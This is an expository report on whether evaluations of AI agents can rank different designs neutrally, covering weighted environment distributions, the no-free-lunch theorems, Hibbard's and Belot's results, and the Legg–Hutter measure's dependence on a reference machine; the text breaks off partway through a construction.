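# Can Evaluations of AI Agents Be Neutral Between Different Designs?

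## What it would mean to compare agents neutrally

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Chess programs, mail-sorting machines, and language models that write and run code are all agents. Researchers evaluate agents by scoring their behaviour in test situations, and readers usually treat the scores as a ranking from best to worst. But any choice of situations suits some designs better than others. An evaluation would be neutral if its ranking did not depend on a choice that favours one design for reasons unrelated to what the evaluators set out to measure. Whether such evaluations exist depends on exactly what we require of them.

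### Agents, environments and scores

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use the example of an automated mail sorter that scans the address on each piece of mail and sends the piece to a bin. The scanned addresses are its observations, and its choices of bin are its actions. Its environment is everything that produces new observations and a score in response to those actions, which here means the feeder that supplies the next letter and the rule that scores correct deliveries, rejected letters and jams. Russell and Subramanian treat the scoring rule as separate from the environment and set by the designer. Legg and Hutter (2007), who propose a definition of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*, include scoring in the environment, which sends a reward with each observation. Including it is more convenient for comparing tests, because two tests with the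 same letters but different penalties for jams then count as two environments.

An agent's policy is the full rule that says what it does after every possible history of observations and actions, including histories it will never meet. Its architecture is the internal workings of the physical system that carries out the policy. (Russell and Subramanian use "architecture" more narrowly, for the machine that runs the agent's program.) In many agents, the architecture includes a decision procedure, which is the method the agent uses to get from its beliefs and goals to an action. Different architectures can produce the same policy. For example, a sorter that runs a neural network and a sorter that runs hand-written rules have the same policy if they always send the same letter to the same bin at the same moment.

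The words "at the same moment" matter because, in Russell and Subramanian's formalism, the policy specifies an action for every tick of the clock, and doing nothing while the program is still computing counts as an action. A slow machine and a fast machine that would eventually give the same answers therefore have different policies, and a test can distinguish them without anyone inspecting their internals. In Russell and Subramanian's example, one decision procedure reaches an expected quality of 0.2 after two seconds, another reaches 0.5 after five, and a third reaches 0.7 after seven. The five-second procedure is the best one to run if the deadline is fixed at six seconds, but the seven-second procedure is best if the deadline is eight.

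A language model agent consists of a model and its harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and controls when it stops. Putting the same model in a different harness creates a different agent, which may well score differently.

To evaluate an agent, one picks environments, finds the agent's expected score in each, and combines the results. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

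Score(π) = Σ p(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score in that environment, and p(μ) is the weight the evaluators give that environment. The weights add up to 1 and together form the environment distribution. Russell and Subramanian write the formula for a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives it as the standard average-case measure for AI systems in general. Every evaluation of this form has an environment distribution, even if nobody wrote it down. For example, a plain average over ten tasks gives each task a weight of 1/10 and every other environment a weight of zero.

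### Two agents and one weight

Suppose agents A and B are both mail sorters, the first environment consists of printed addresses, and the second of handwritten ones. A scores 0.9 on print and 0.2 on handwriting. B scores 0.5 on both. Let w be the weight of the printed mail, so that handwriting gets 1 − w. Then B's total is 0.5 whatever w is, and A's is

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w.

A leads only if 0.2 + 0.7w > 0.5, that is, if w is greater than 3/7 (about 0.43). At equal weights A wins by 0.55 to 0.50, but at w = 0.4 B wins by 0.50 to 0.48, even though neither machine has changed.

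If A had scored 0.6 on handwriting, it would have led in both environments, and no weighting could have put B ahead. The problem arises when each agent leads in at least one environment, because the choice of weights then determines which one ranks first.

Scoring scales and test length can also act as weights, even though they don't look like weights. Hernández-Orallo points out that a problem scored from 0 to 10,000 will far outweigh one scored from 0 to 1. If the evaluators of A and B awarded ten points for a handwritten letter instead of one, the threshold for w would rise from 3/7 to 15/17, and B would win at equal weights by 2.75 to 1.45. To show the effect of test length, Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in each round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent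 has 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer takes the lead only after round 640, so tests of 500 and 1,000 rounds would have different winners.

Dropping the weighted sum doesn't help much either, because someone still has to decide which result counts. Hernández-Orallo lists worst-case and best-case scoring as alternatives. B wins 0.5 to 0.2 if agents are scored by their worst result, but A wins 0.9 to 0.5 if they are scored by their best. He adds that when a research team chooses the problems it tests its own method on, the average it reports may really be a best case.

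### Three things "neutral" can demand

People who call a test biased against some kind of agent may be making any of three complaints. One complaint can apply to an evaluation when another does not, so it helps to distinguish them.

One demand is that agents that behave alike should score alike, however they were built. The weighted sum above meets this demand because it depends only on the agent's policy. A test violates it by rewarding the way an agent makes its choices. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a defence of a new rule for rational choice, describes an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and a reliable predictor who rewards exactly the agents that follow this rule and punishes all others. An agent that made the same choice after weighing its options carefully would still be punished. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair"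 when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This standard is somewhat stricter than requiring equal scores for equal behaviour. A predictor who rewards agents for what they would do in a different dilemma violates it, even though two agents with the same full policy would receive the same reward.

The fault also occurs outside thought experiments. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call one form of it mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model which solves a problem by a non-human method lacks the ability, however well it performs. Suppose a firm needs a person or machine to add up its ledgers. It tests candidates on sums drawn at random from last year's books, presents the sums in a form each candidate can read, and deducts marks for any method that schools do not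 teach. The sums suit the job and every candidate has a fair chance at them, but two candidates with identical answers can get different marks because they used different methods.

A neutral comparison can still take account of how agents work when this affects what they would do. Millière and Rathkopf, for example, would not credit a system with competence at addition if it merely looked up memorised sums in a giant table. The table and a general method for adding are different policies, and an evaluator can distinguish them by testing sums that are missing from the table. She can also look inside an agent, as long as she uses what she finds to work out what the agent would do.

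A separate requirement is that no unjustified choice of environments should decide the ranking. A tester who sets w to one half for convenience still gives equal scores for equal behaviour, but A then wins because of an arbitrary number. Something similar can happen even when nobody chooses a number. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) re-examined the results of 20 agents, including humans, on 54 Atari video games. It attributed the machines' better-than-human record to the selection of games, which was skewed towards those that agents of the time played well and had fewer that tested skills specific to humans.

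The word "unjustified" is essential to that demand. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that selecting problems inevitably biases the results, since every practical test must use particular problems. If he is right, a ban on choosing would rule out testing. Evaluators can still give a reason for their choice that does not refer to which agent wins. They need a reason only where the choice affects the result. If every defensible value of w is above one half, A wins on all of them, and nobody has to settle whether 0.6 or 0.7 is correct.

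The remaining demand is equal opportunity to score, which educational testing has long dealt with. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) adopts from the profession's standards the idea that test takers should have an "unobstructed opportunity" to show where they stand on whatever the test measures. It distinguishes target skills, which the test is meant to measure, from access skills, which a person needs to take the test. Small print obstructs some pupils and not others, even when they all get the same page, so identical treatment does not always give equal opportunity.

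A test can meet this standard and still fail in its choice of environments, as when every agent gets the same time, tools and instructions but the maker of one agent picks the tasks. The reverse also happens. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen later noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The problem was that the study had treated two different environments as the same one, not that it had chosen the wrong sentences.

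In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that gives equal scores for equal behaviour but does not give agents equal opportunity. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent who follows their theory, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Only actions count, and any agent with Fiona's policy would fare exactly as she does. But Fiona can never win, while agents who reason differently sometimes can. The natural fix is to compare her result with that of a rival, Carl, in a game of "act differently from Carl". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they do not know how to make such substitutions in a principled and general way.

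Equal opportunity is also hard to apply because people disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. The models failed a fair test if counting is part of the ability being tested, but the test obstructed them if counting is only a skill needed to take it. Running the puzzles more carefully won't settle this, because someone has to decide what the test is meant to measure.

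### Tests for a purpose and tests of ability

Sometimes that is easy. A bank's mail room where four in five letters have printed addresses should set w at 0.8 and buy machine A, which scores 0.76 there. An office where only a third are printed should buy B, since A scores just 0.43 there. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because each is relative to a stated purpose, and anyone can check the weights by counting envelopes. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, makes this dependence part of his definition of "pragmatic general intelligence", which is the capability to achieve goals relative to given prior distributions over goals and environments. If the distributions change, then by definition so does the capability being measured. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) similarly requires designers of tests with names like "mathematical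 ability" to define the term for a specific purpose and context before they can validate anything.

Other evaluators want to know what an agent can do in general, including in situations that nobody has listed. Hernández-Orallo calls this ability-oriented rather than task-oriented evaluation, and thinks it is the right kind for general-purpose systems. There is a good argument for it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that users care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and that they care about benchmark scores only as estimates of that ability. A buyer who does not know next year's tasks cannot measure an agent's performance on them directly.

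General and specialised tests are formally very close. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design a test that would not favour any particular kind of system, living or artificial. They note that narrowing the class of environments turns the same test into a specialised one. For instance, if it includes only environments in which actions affect rewards but not later observations, it measures the ability to predict sequences. Both kinds of test use the same weighted sum, but they get the weights from different places. For the mail room, the weights come from the mail. A general test has to get them from some principle, and that principle can't be to weight all environments equally. Legg and Hutter note that there are infinitely many environments, so some must weigh more than others, and where an even weighting does make sense, the no-free-lunch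 theorems show that all methods score the same.

Critics conclude that the general claim is too strong. Wang holds that no common measure is meaningful between systems built on very different understandings of intelligence, and that a single test contributes evidence but is never conclusive. Raji and colleagues, quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), call it "dangerous and deceptive" to present a benchmark as general purpose. The ability a benchmark is named for is also a poor guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks for the same one. This weakens claims to have measured reasoning in particular. It may support overall rankings,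 because when different tests put the agents in the same order, the weights given to each test make little difference to the result.

So a claim about general ability can be meaningful, but it is harder to defend than a claim about a purpose. If the bank has misjudged its mail, a clerk can count the mail and correct the weight, but it is not obvious what the designers of a general test should count to correct theirs. For any ranking of unlike agents, we can at least ask which choice fixed it (a weight, a unit, a stopping time, a list of tasks, a page of instructions) and whether the people who made that choice could justify it without pointing to the winner. For A and B, the choice was w. The bank could justify 0.8, but the tester who preferred equal weights had no justification for 0.5, even though he also put A first.

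## The no-free-lunch theorems and the average over all problems

One way to avoid favouring particular environments is to include every possible one and weight them all equally, so nobody has to pick a value for w. Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every search method, including random guessing, gets the same score under this weighting. Later authors have often cited the result as proof that no general-purpose method can exist. A similar theorem holds for agents that act in an environment. If the even average is the only neutral one, a neutral ranking of agents is impossible.

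### The theorem and why it holds

In Wolpert and Macready's setting, a problem is a function that assigns a value to each point in a search space. For example, the points might be mixtures of chemicals, and the values might be the recovery rates of patients who take them. A search algorithm queries a point, receives its value, and chooses the next point using all the results so far. In this report's terms, the algorithm is the agent, its queries are its actions, and the function is the environment.

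The theorem has four conditions. The search space and the set of possible values are both finite. The algorithm never queries the same point twice. Its score depends only on the values it finds, and not, for instance, on its computing time. Finally, the average gives equal weight to every function from the points to the values. Under these conditions, for any algorithms a and b, any number of queries m, and any sequence y of m values,

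Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all functions f. Each sequence of values therefore comes up equally often for both algorithms, so any score computed from the sequences has the same average. Wolpert and Macready note that someone looking for a maximum does no better on average by climbing towards higher values than by descending towards lower ones.

The proof is mostly counting. Suppose there are n points and k possible values. After m queries, k^(n−m) functions are still consistent with the results. At any unvisited point, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions take each possible value. The next value is therefore equally likely to be any of the k, whichever new point the algorithm queries and whatever the earlier results were. This holds at every step, so no strategy for choosing points can help.

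There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. Suppose an algorithm can query two points and succeeds if it finds a 1. It fails only if both values are 0, which is true of two functions, one for each possible value at the third point. It therefore succeeds on six of the eight, or 3/4. This holds for any two distinct points, even if the algorithm uses the first value to choose the second point. The table compares an algorithm that queries point 1 and then point 2 with one that queries point 3 and then point 2.

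| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Non-decreasing? | Points 1, 2 find a 1? | Points 3, 2 find a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | no | yes | yes |

Four of the functions are non-decreasing, meaning that their values never fall from one point to the next. On these four, the algorithm that starts at the last point succeeds three times and the one that queries the first two points succeeds twice, so their scores are 3/4 and 1/2. The algorithm that starts at the last point doesn't need its second query here, because a 0 at the last point means that every value is 0. On the remaining four functions, it succeeds three times and the other algorithm succeeds every time, so each algorithm succeeds on six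 of the eight functions overall.

The result also depends on the ban on repeated queries. An algorithm that queried point 1 twice would succeed on only half of the eight functions. Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that many real algorithms revisit points, so they count only distinct queries. The theorem therefore doesn't account for differences in how much effort algorithms waste on repeated queries.

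The no-free-lunch theorems concern only averages. Wolpert and Macready construct two algorithms and a scoring rule for which the first algorithm beats the second by two points on some function, but the second never beats the first by that much. The second algorithm's smaller wins on other functions keep the averages equal. An evaluator could therefore rank the two by their largest margins of victory without knowing which problems are likely.

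### Which averages produce a tie

An even average over all functions is sufficient for a tie, but not necessary. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version of the theorem that covers equal weights on any set of functions. All algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set. The three functions with a single 1 form such a set, and any two queries find the 1 in two cases out of three. The non-decreasing functions do not form one, because swapping the first and last values of 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 0, 0, which decreases.

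Igel and Toussaint extend this to unequal weights. They require two functions to have the same probability whenever they contain each value the same number of times, regardless of where those values are located. For example, the all-0 function could have a probability of 0.4, each function with one 1 a probability of 0.1, each with two 1s a probability of 0.05, and the all-1 function a probability of 0.15. With these weights, any two queries still succeed with probability 0.5.

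To prove that the condition is necessary, Igel and Toussaint take two functions, f and g, with different probabilities and the same values arranged differently. One algorithm visits the points in a fixed order. The other visits them in a shuffled order, in which g produces the same sequence of values that f produces in the fixed order. An algorithm scores 1 if it finds exactly that sequence and 0 otherwise. The first algorithm's expected score is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g, so the two scores differ in expectation.

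Few sets of functions meet the condition. In the example with three points, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed under permutation. With eight points, the same formula gives 511 out of about 10^77. Igel and Toussaint also show that realistic restrictions break the condition. A set is not closed if neighbouring points can't differ in value by the largest possible amount, or if functions can't have the maximum number of local minima. For a randomly chosen set of weights, the probability of meeting the condition is zero.

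Knowing that some algorithm has an advantage does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. If the four functions had been non-increasing, the best starting point would have been the first point instead of the last. Wolpert and Macready anticipated the objection that real problems have structure. They answered that structure can justify a choice of algorithm only if it is known and built into the algorithm. They also pointed out that algorithms tie when averaged over all possible probability distributions, just as they do over all possible functions.

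### Agents that act in an environment

A search problem is a very simple environment, since a query reveals a value but changes nothing. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions affect what happens next. His environments are finite-state machines. Each has n internal states and a table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for every state and action. The agent sees the observations and rewards but not the states. Its score in an environment is a weighted average of its expected rewards over a fixed number of time steps.

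Hibbard gives equal weight to every n-state machine that can never return to a state it has left and that runs long enough to complete the test. He proves that every agent then gets the same score, which is the unweighted average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, that score is 1/2.

The proof pairs up machines that differ only in the reward for one action a in one state s. For any two possible rewards, each machine that gives the first has a partner that gives the second. Changing a reward doesn't change which states follow, so both machines satisfy the no-repeat condition. They also behave identically until the agent reaches s, so the agent is equally likely in both to be in s and take action a at any given time step. Since this holds for every state, action and pair of rewards, each reward is equally common at each time step across all machines. The expected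 reward at every step is then the plain average of the possible rewards, and so is the weighted average over the steps.

Repeated states would break the pairing, because an agent that had already received the altered reward could act differently on its next visit. For example, suppose a test has two steps, the actions are left and right, and each action in each state has a reward of 0 or 1. The learner starts with left, repeats it if the reward was 1, and switches to right if it was 0. The contrarian also starts with left, but switches to right after a 1 and repeats left after a 0. A third agent always goes left.

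If the environment moves to a new state after the first step, the rewards there are independent of the earlier ones, and all three agents average 1/2. If it stays in the same state, there are only four possible environments, because left and right each have a single fixed reward. On the second step, the learner gets a reward of 1 in three of the four environments, and the contrarian gets it in one. Over both steps, the learner averages 5/8, the agent that always goes left averages 1/2, and the contrarian averages 3/8.

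Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the no-repeat condition, since the second law of thermodynamics rules out an exact return to an earlier state. People learn anyway, because they recognise new situations as similar to old ones. The condition therefore can't produce the tie by itself. If the rewards in the example's two states always matched, the environment would still never repeat a state, but the learner would score 5/8 again. The tie also requires the even weighting, which makes the rewards in one state independent of those in all the others.

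### Whether a tie is the neutral result

According to the argument against fair rankings, a fair evaluation must not favour any environment, so it must weight them all equally. All agents would then tie, so any ranking would come from favouring some environments over others. A related worry, that every intelligence is specialised for some range of problems, came up when the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disputed whether human intelligence is general.

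Giving every problem equal weight is itself an assumption. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) observes that a uniform average amounts to a single situation, in which the correct answers are completely random and nothing can be learned. Hibbard makes much the same point about his own result, since under his weighting an environment's past behaviour carries no information about its future behaviour. Equal scores are correct for such a world, but they do not show that the agents would do equally well in another.

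The mail sorters from the previous section illustrate this. Suppose the bank has ten bins and averages over every possible rule for assigning scanned addresses to bins. Machines A and B would each put one letter in ten into the right bin, and so would a machine that chose bins at random. The bank would have no reason to choose a sorter based on this average, because it ignores everything the bank knows about its mail, including that two scans of the same address belong in the same bin.

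It is also unclear what should get equal weight, so an evaluator who says she weighted everything equally needs to specify what she weighted. Hibbard notes that different machines can behave identically, so weighting all machines equally gives more weight to behaviours that many machines produce. Weighting the behaviours equally gives a different distribution. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that if a computer program generates the problem, it is more natural to be even-handed between programs than between functions. That choice leads to a distribution that strongly favours simple functions.

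The argument does establish the weaker claim that ranking agents with different designs requires a premise about which environments matter, and logic alone can't supply that premise. Even the bank, which can count its envelopes, has to assume that next year's mail will resemble last year's. The premise therefore needs support, and the replies to the theorems differ mainly in how they justify it.

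### Structure in the world

The simplest reply is that the world is not random. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the even weighting "misguided", and ask whether someone who has seen only black ravens should consider every colour equally likely for the next one. Scientists and everyone else rely on patterns continuing, and this has worked well. But Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge the standard objection, which goes back to Hume, that it is circular to trust patterns to continue because they have continued so far.

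A version of Hume's objection appears in the no-free-lunch theorems. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove that using past problems to learn what kinds of problem to expect doesn't help if every possible series of problems has equal weight, since learning how to learn is itself a learning problem. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes some function on the numbers 0 to 18, and survives a day only if its output equals that day's input. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the original population was an even sample of all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on day four, because selection can only strengthen a useful bias that the population already has.

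Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence about the structure of real problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all possible datasets are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data will produce them. They prove that if the labels in a large dataset are drawn uniformly at random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing. They also show that trained neural networks can compress the labels of most of the real tabular and image datasets they tested to well below the size expected of random labels.

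In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data, on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images by turning each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained image-recognition networks on these images. Such networks are built to exploit relations between neighbouring pixels, and those relations were meaningless in these images, but the networks still predicted the labels well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to a bias toward simple solutions. They found a similar bias in language models. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas, and even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings tended to produce simple sequences.

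Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are not directly relevant to building real models. Their results are good evidence against the common inference that every field needs its own specialised method. They help less in ranking two general-purpose agents, since both may prefer simple solutions. People also collected the datasets because they expected to predict something from them, so the datasets are not a sample of all the problems an agent might face. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any assignment of probabilities counts as a preference for simplicity in some description language. Evidence that real data are simple in ordinary programming languages is informative, but it doesn't determine an exact set of weights.

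Everitt and colleagues tested how much a preference for simplicity helps in Wolpert and Macready's original setting. They used the universal distribution, which gives each function a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function from a description of the search space and the possible values. Each extra bit halves a function's weight.

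They prove that the tie disappears once the search space is large enough. Some functions are 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program can describe the function, however large the space is. But there are too few short programs to describe every location, so some of these functions need programs that get longer as the space grows. The two kinds of function contain the same values but have different weights, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition. Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for the practical measure of how many queries an algorithm needs to find the maximum.

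The advantage is limited, however, because under the universal distribution the expected number of queries still grows in proportion to the size of the search space for any algorithm. This happens because those same functions with a single 1 are simple but hard to search. In a space of a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify where the 1 is. But if every location is equally likely, an algorithm needs about 500,000 queries on average to find it, since each zero it finds rules out only one point.

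Everitt and colleagues caution that the proportion in their bound may be tiny, on the order of 2^(−100) for an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, so the theorem allows large differences between algorithms. They also note that simplicity helps much more in prediction, where methods based on the universal distribution are optimal in a certain sense. A searching agent must use queries to learn about the function, while a predictor gets its data whatever it guesses. A weighting that clearly separates predictors might therefore separate searchers much less.

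Hibbard proposes writing test environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with numerical observations and actions and upper and lower limits on program length. Similar actions would then often have similar results, as they do in the physical world. The lower limit is meant to stop a few very short programs from dominating the score, as he shows they can under Legg and Hutter's measure. He openly designs the test to resemble our world and defends it on those grounds.

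### Results that do not use an average

All these replies are objections to averaging over all problems with equal weight. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results to which these objections don't apply, because he doesn't use an average. In his simplest case, an agent predicts each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. The agent succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, its predictions are always right.

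Every method succeeds on infinitely many sequences, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on them, but it fails on a larger infinity of sequences. Any finite opening, continued with the method's own predictions, gives exactly one infinite sequence. Every sequence on which the method succeeds can be produced this way from some opening. The finite openings can be listed one after another, so the sequences on which the method succeeds can be listed too. The set of all infinite sequences is too large to list, so in this sense the method fails on almost all of them.

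Belot also considers a more lenient standard, which allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. For each method, the infinite set of sequences on which it succeeds is then the same size as the set on which it fails. But the set of successes is still "meagre", which means negligible in a precise topological sense. This result depends on the topology, the rule for which sequences count as close to each other. Belot thinks the standard choice is well motivated for sequences, but he is less sure about it when agents have to forecast probabilities.

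Two of Belot's other results matter more for comparisons between agents. Every method has what he calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite digit, and the two never succeed on the same sequence. Comparing the sizes of their success sets never favours the method over its twin. To prefer one of them, we have to consider which sequences are likely or important. Belot concludes that to adopt a way of learning is to "make a bet about what the world is like".

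But some pairs of methods can be ranked without such a bet. For any method and any list of sequences, Belot constructs a second method that succeeds wherever the first does and also on everything in the list. It alternates between the first method and one designed for the list, switching each time it makes a mistake, so it eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that either can learn. By the standard of eventual success, the second method is at least as good as the first on every sequence, so no choice of weights can rank it below the first. The same construction can improve on any method, so there is no best method, though some are better than others.

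Such rankings are easier to find when the range of environments is narrower. In Belot's example, the task is to forecast the probability of heads from independent tosses of one coin of unknown bias. A forecaster that tracks the frequency of heads will almost certainly approach the right answer, whatever the bias is. One that always says 1/2 is right only if the coin is fair. An evaluator can rank the first above the second on long-run performance without deciding how likely each bias is, but she has to justify testing them only on coin tosses.

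## The Legg–Hutter measure and the choice of reference machine

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a general ranking of agents needs uneven weights, so someone has to justify those weights. Legg and Hutter base theirs on simplicity. Their measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to this weighting because it is not uniform. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and critics have shown that the right choice of language can put almost any agent at or near the top of the ranking.

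### The measure, term by term

An agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

This is the usual weighted sum over environments, with 2^(−K(μ)) as the weight of environment μ. As before, π is the agent's policy.

The sum runs over all computable environments. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each next observation and reward from the history so far. Computable environments can still be random. For example, a short program can assign each side of a fair coin a probability of 1/2, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one, and they argue that little is lost, since no known law of physics is uncomputable.

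V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. To keep it finite, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards, for instance by making each step's reward worth 95% of the previous step's. They rejected this because the rate would be one more arbitrary choice, and at 95% an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. With a cap on the total, each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time, so the preference between early and late rewards becomes part of the choice of environments.

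K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program on a reference machine. The machine must be universal, meaning it can simulate any other computer given a suitable interpreter. An environment with a 3-bit shortest program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit shortest program has a weight of 1/1,024. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

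Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already do this. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. The simple explanation is sometimes wrong, as in one of their examples, where a questioner hands over a $10 note each time the player answers "yes", but will shoot the player for a "yes" in the thirteenth round. A sensible player keeps saying "yes" and is shot, while a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive. Environments where simple patterns continue get more weight, which is meant to reward the sensible player on average.

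*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance in decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Hibbard objects that the razor applies to answers, whereas test environments are questions. He adds that longer programs can pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. He concedes that with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. For the same reason, a finite number of environments determine all but a tiny part of any agent's score.

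The measure gives plausible results for simple agents. Legg and Hutter describe a basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. They rank it above both an agent that acts at random and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which excels in one environment of small weight but is useless in nearly all others.

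AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score because the measure is the quantity it maximises. AIXI starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its beliefs about which environment it is in. It revises them as it observes more, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

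Legg and Hutter held that their measure was unbiased. The mixture of verbal, logical and visual puzzles in a human intelligence test reflects its designers' culture and theories. By contrast, every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so they regarded computation as a fundamental property that belongs to no culture or species. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter still described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

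But Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change agents' relative scores. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by restricting its number of internal states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents, and reported that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice of machine either. They did not prove that this holds in general.

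### What the invariance theorem protects

The main reason for ignoring the choice of machine is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) − c ≤ K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

for every object x. The proof is short. Machine V can run an interpreter for U, so any program for U becomes a program for V once the interpreter is placed in front of it. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Theorists therefore often pick one machine and move on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, states the theorem and uses a single fixed "reference" machine.

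This is reasonable for prediction. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI builds on, forecasts the next symbol of a sequence by weighting every program by its length. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong forecasts is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of errors. If a bad choice of machine causes 1,000 extra errors, they amount to 0.1% of the first million forecasts and a smaller percentage as the sequence continues.

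In a ranking of agents, by contrast, the effect of a difference in complexity never fades, because the weights in the score are fixed. A difference of c bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c, and even one bit can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of two mail sorters, A scores 0.9 on print and 0.2 on handwriting, and B scores 0.5 on both. If these are the only environments, and the shortest program on machine U takes 10 bits for print and 11 for handwriting, then print has two thirds of the weight and A wins by 0.67 to 0.50. If machine V reverses the two lengths, print has one third of the weight and B wins by 0.50 to 0.43. The invariance theorem holds in this example with c = 1.

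AIXI may also stay wrong forever about actions it never tries, because an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it observes the next symbol whatever it forecast. AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do still becomes accurate over time.

### One environment with half the weight

Hibbard proved that the choice of machine can bias the measure towards any computable environment. His Proposition 1 states that for any such environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score is half its score in μ plus at most ε.

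To build it, start with an ordinary universal machine and define a new one that treats programs as follows:

- The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment μ.
- A program that starts with ten zeros runs whatever follows them on the ordinary machine.
- A program that starts with between one and nine zeros and then a 1 never finishes.

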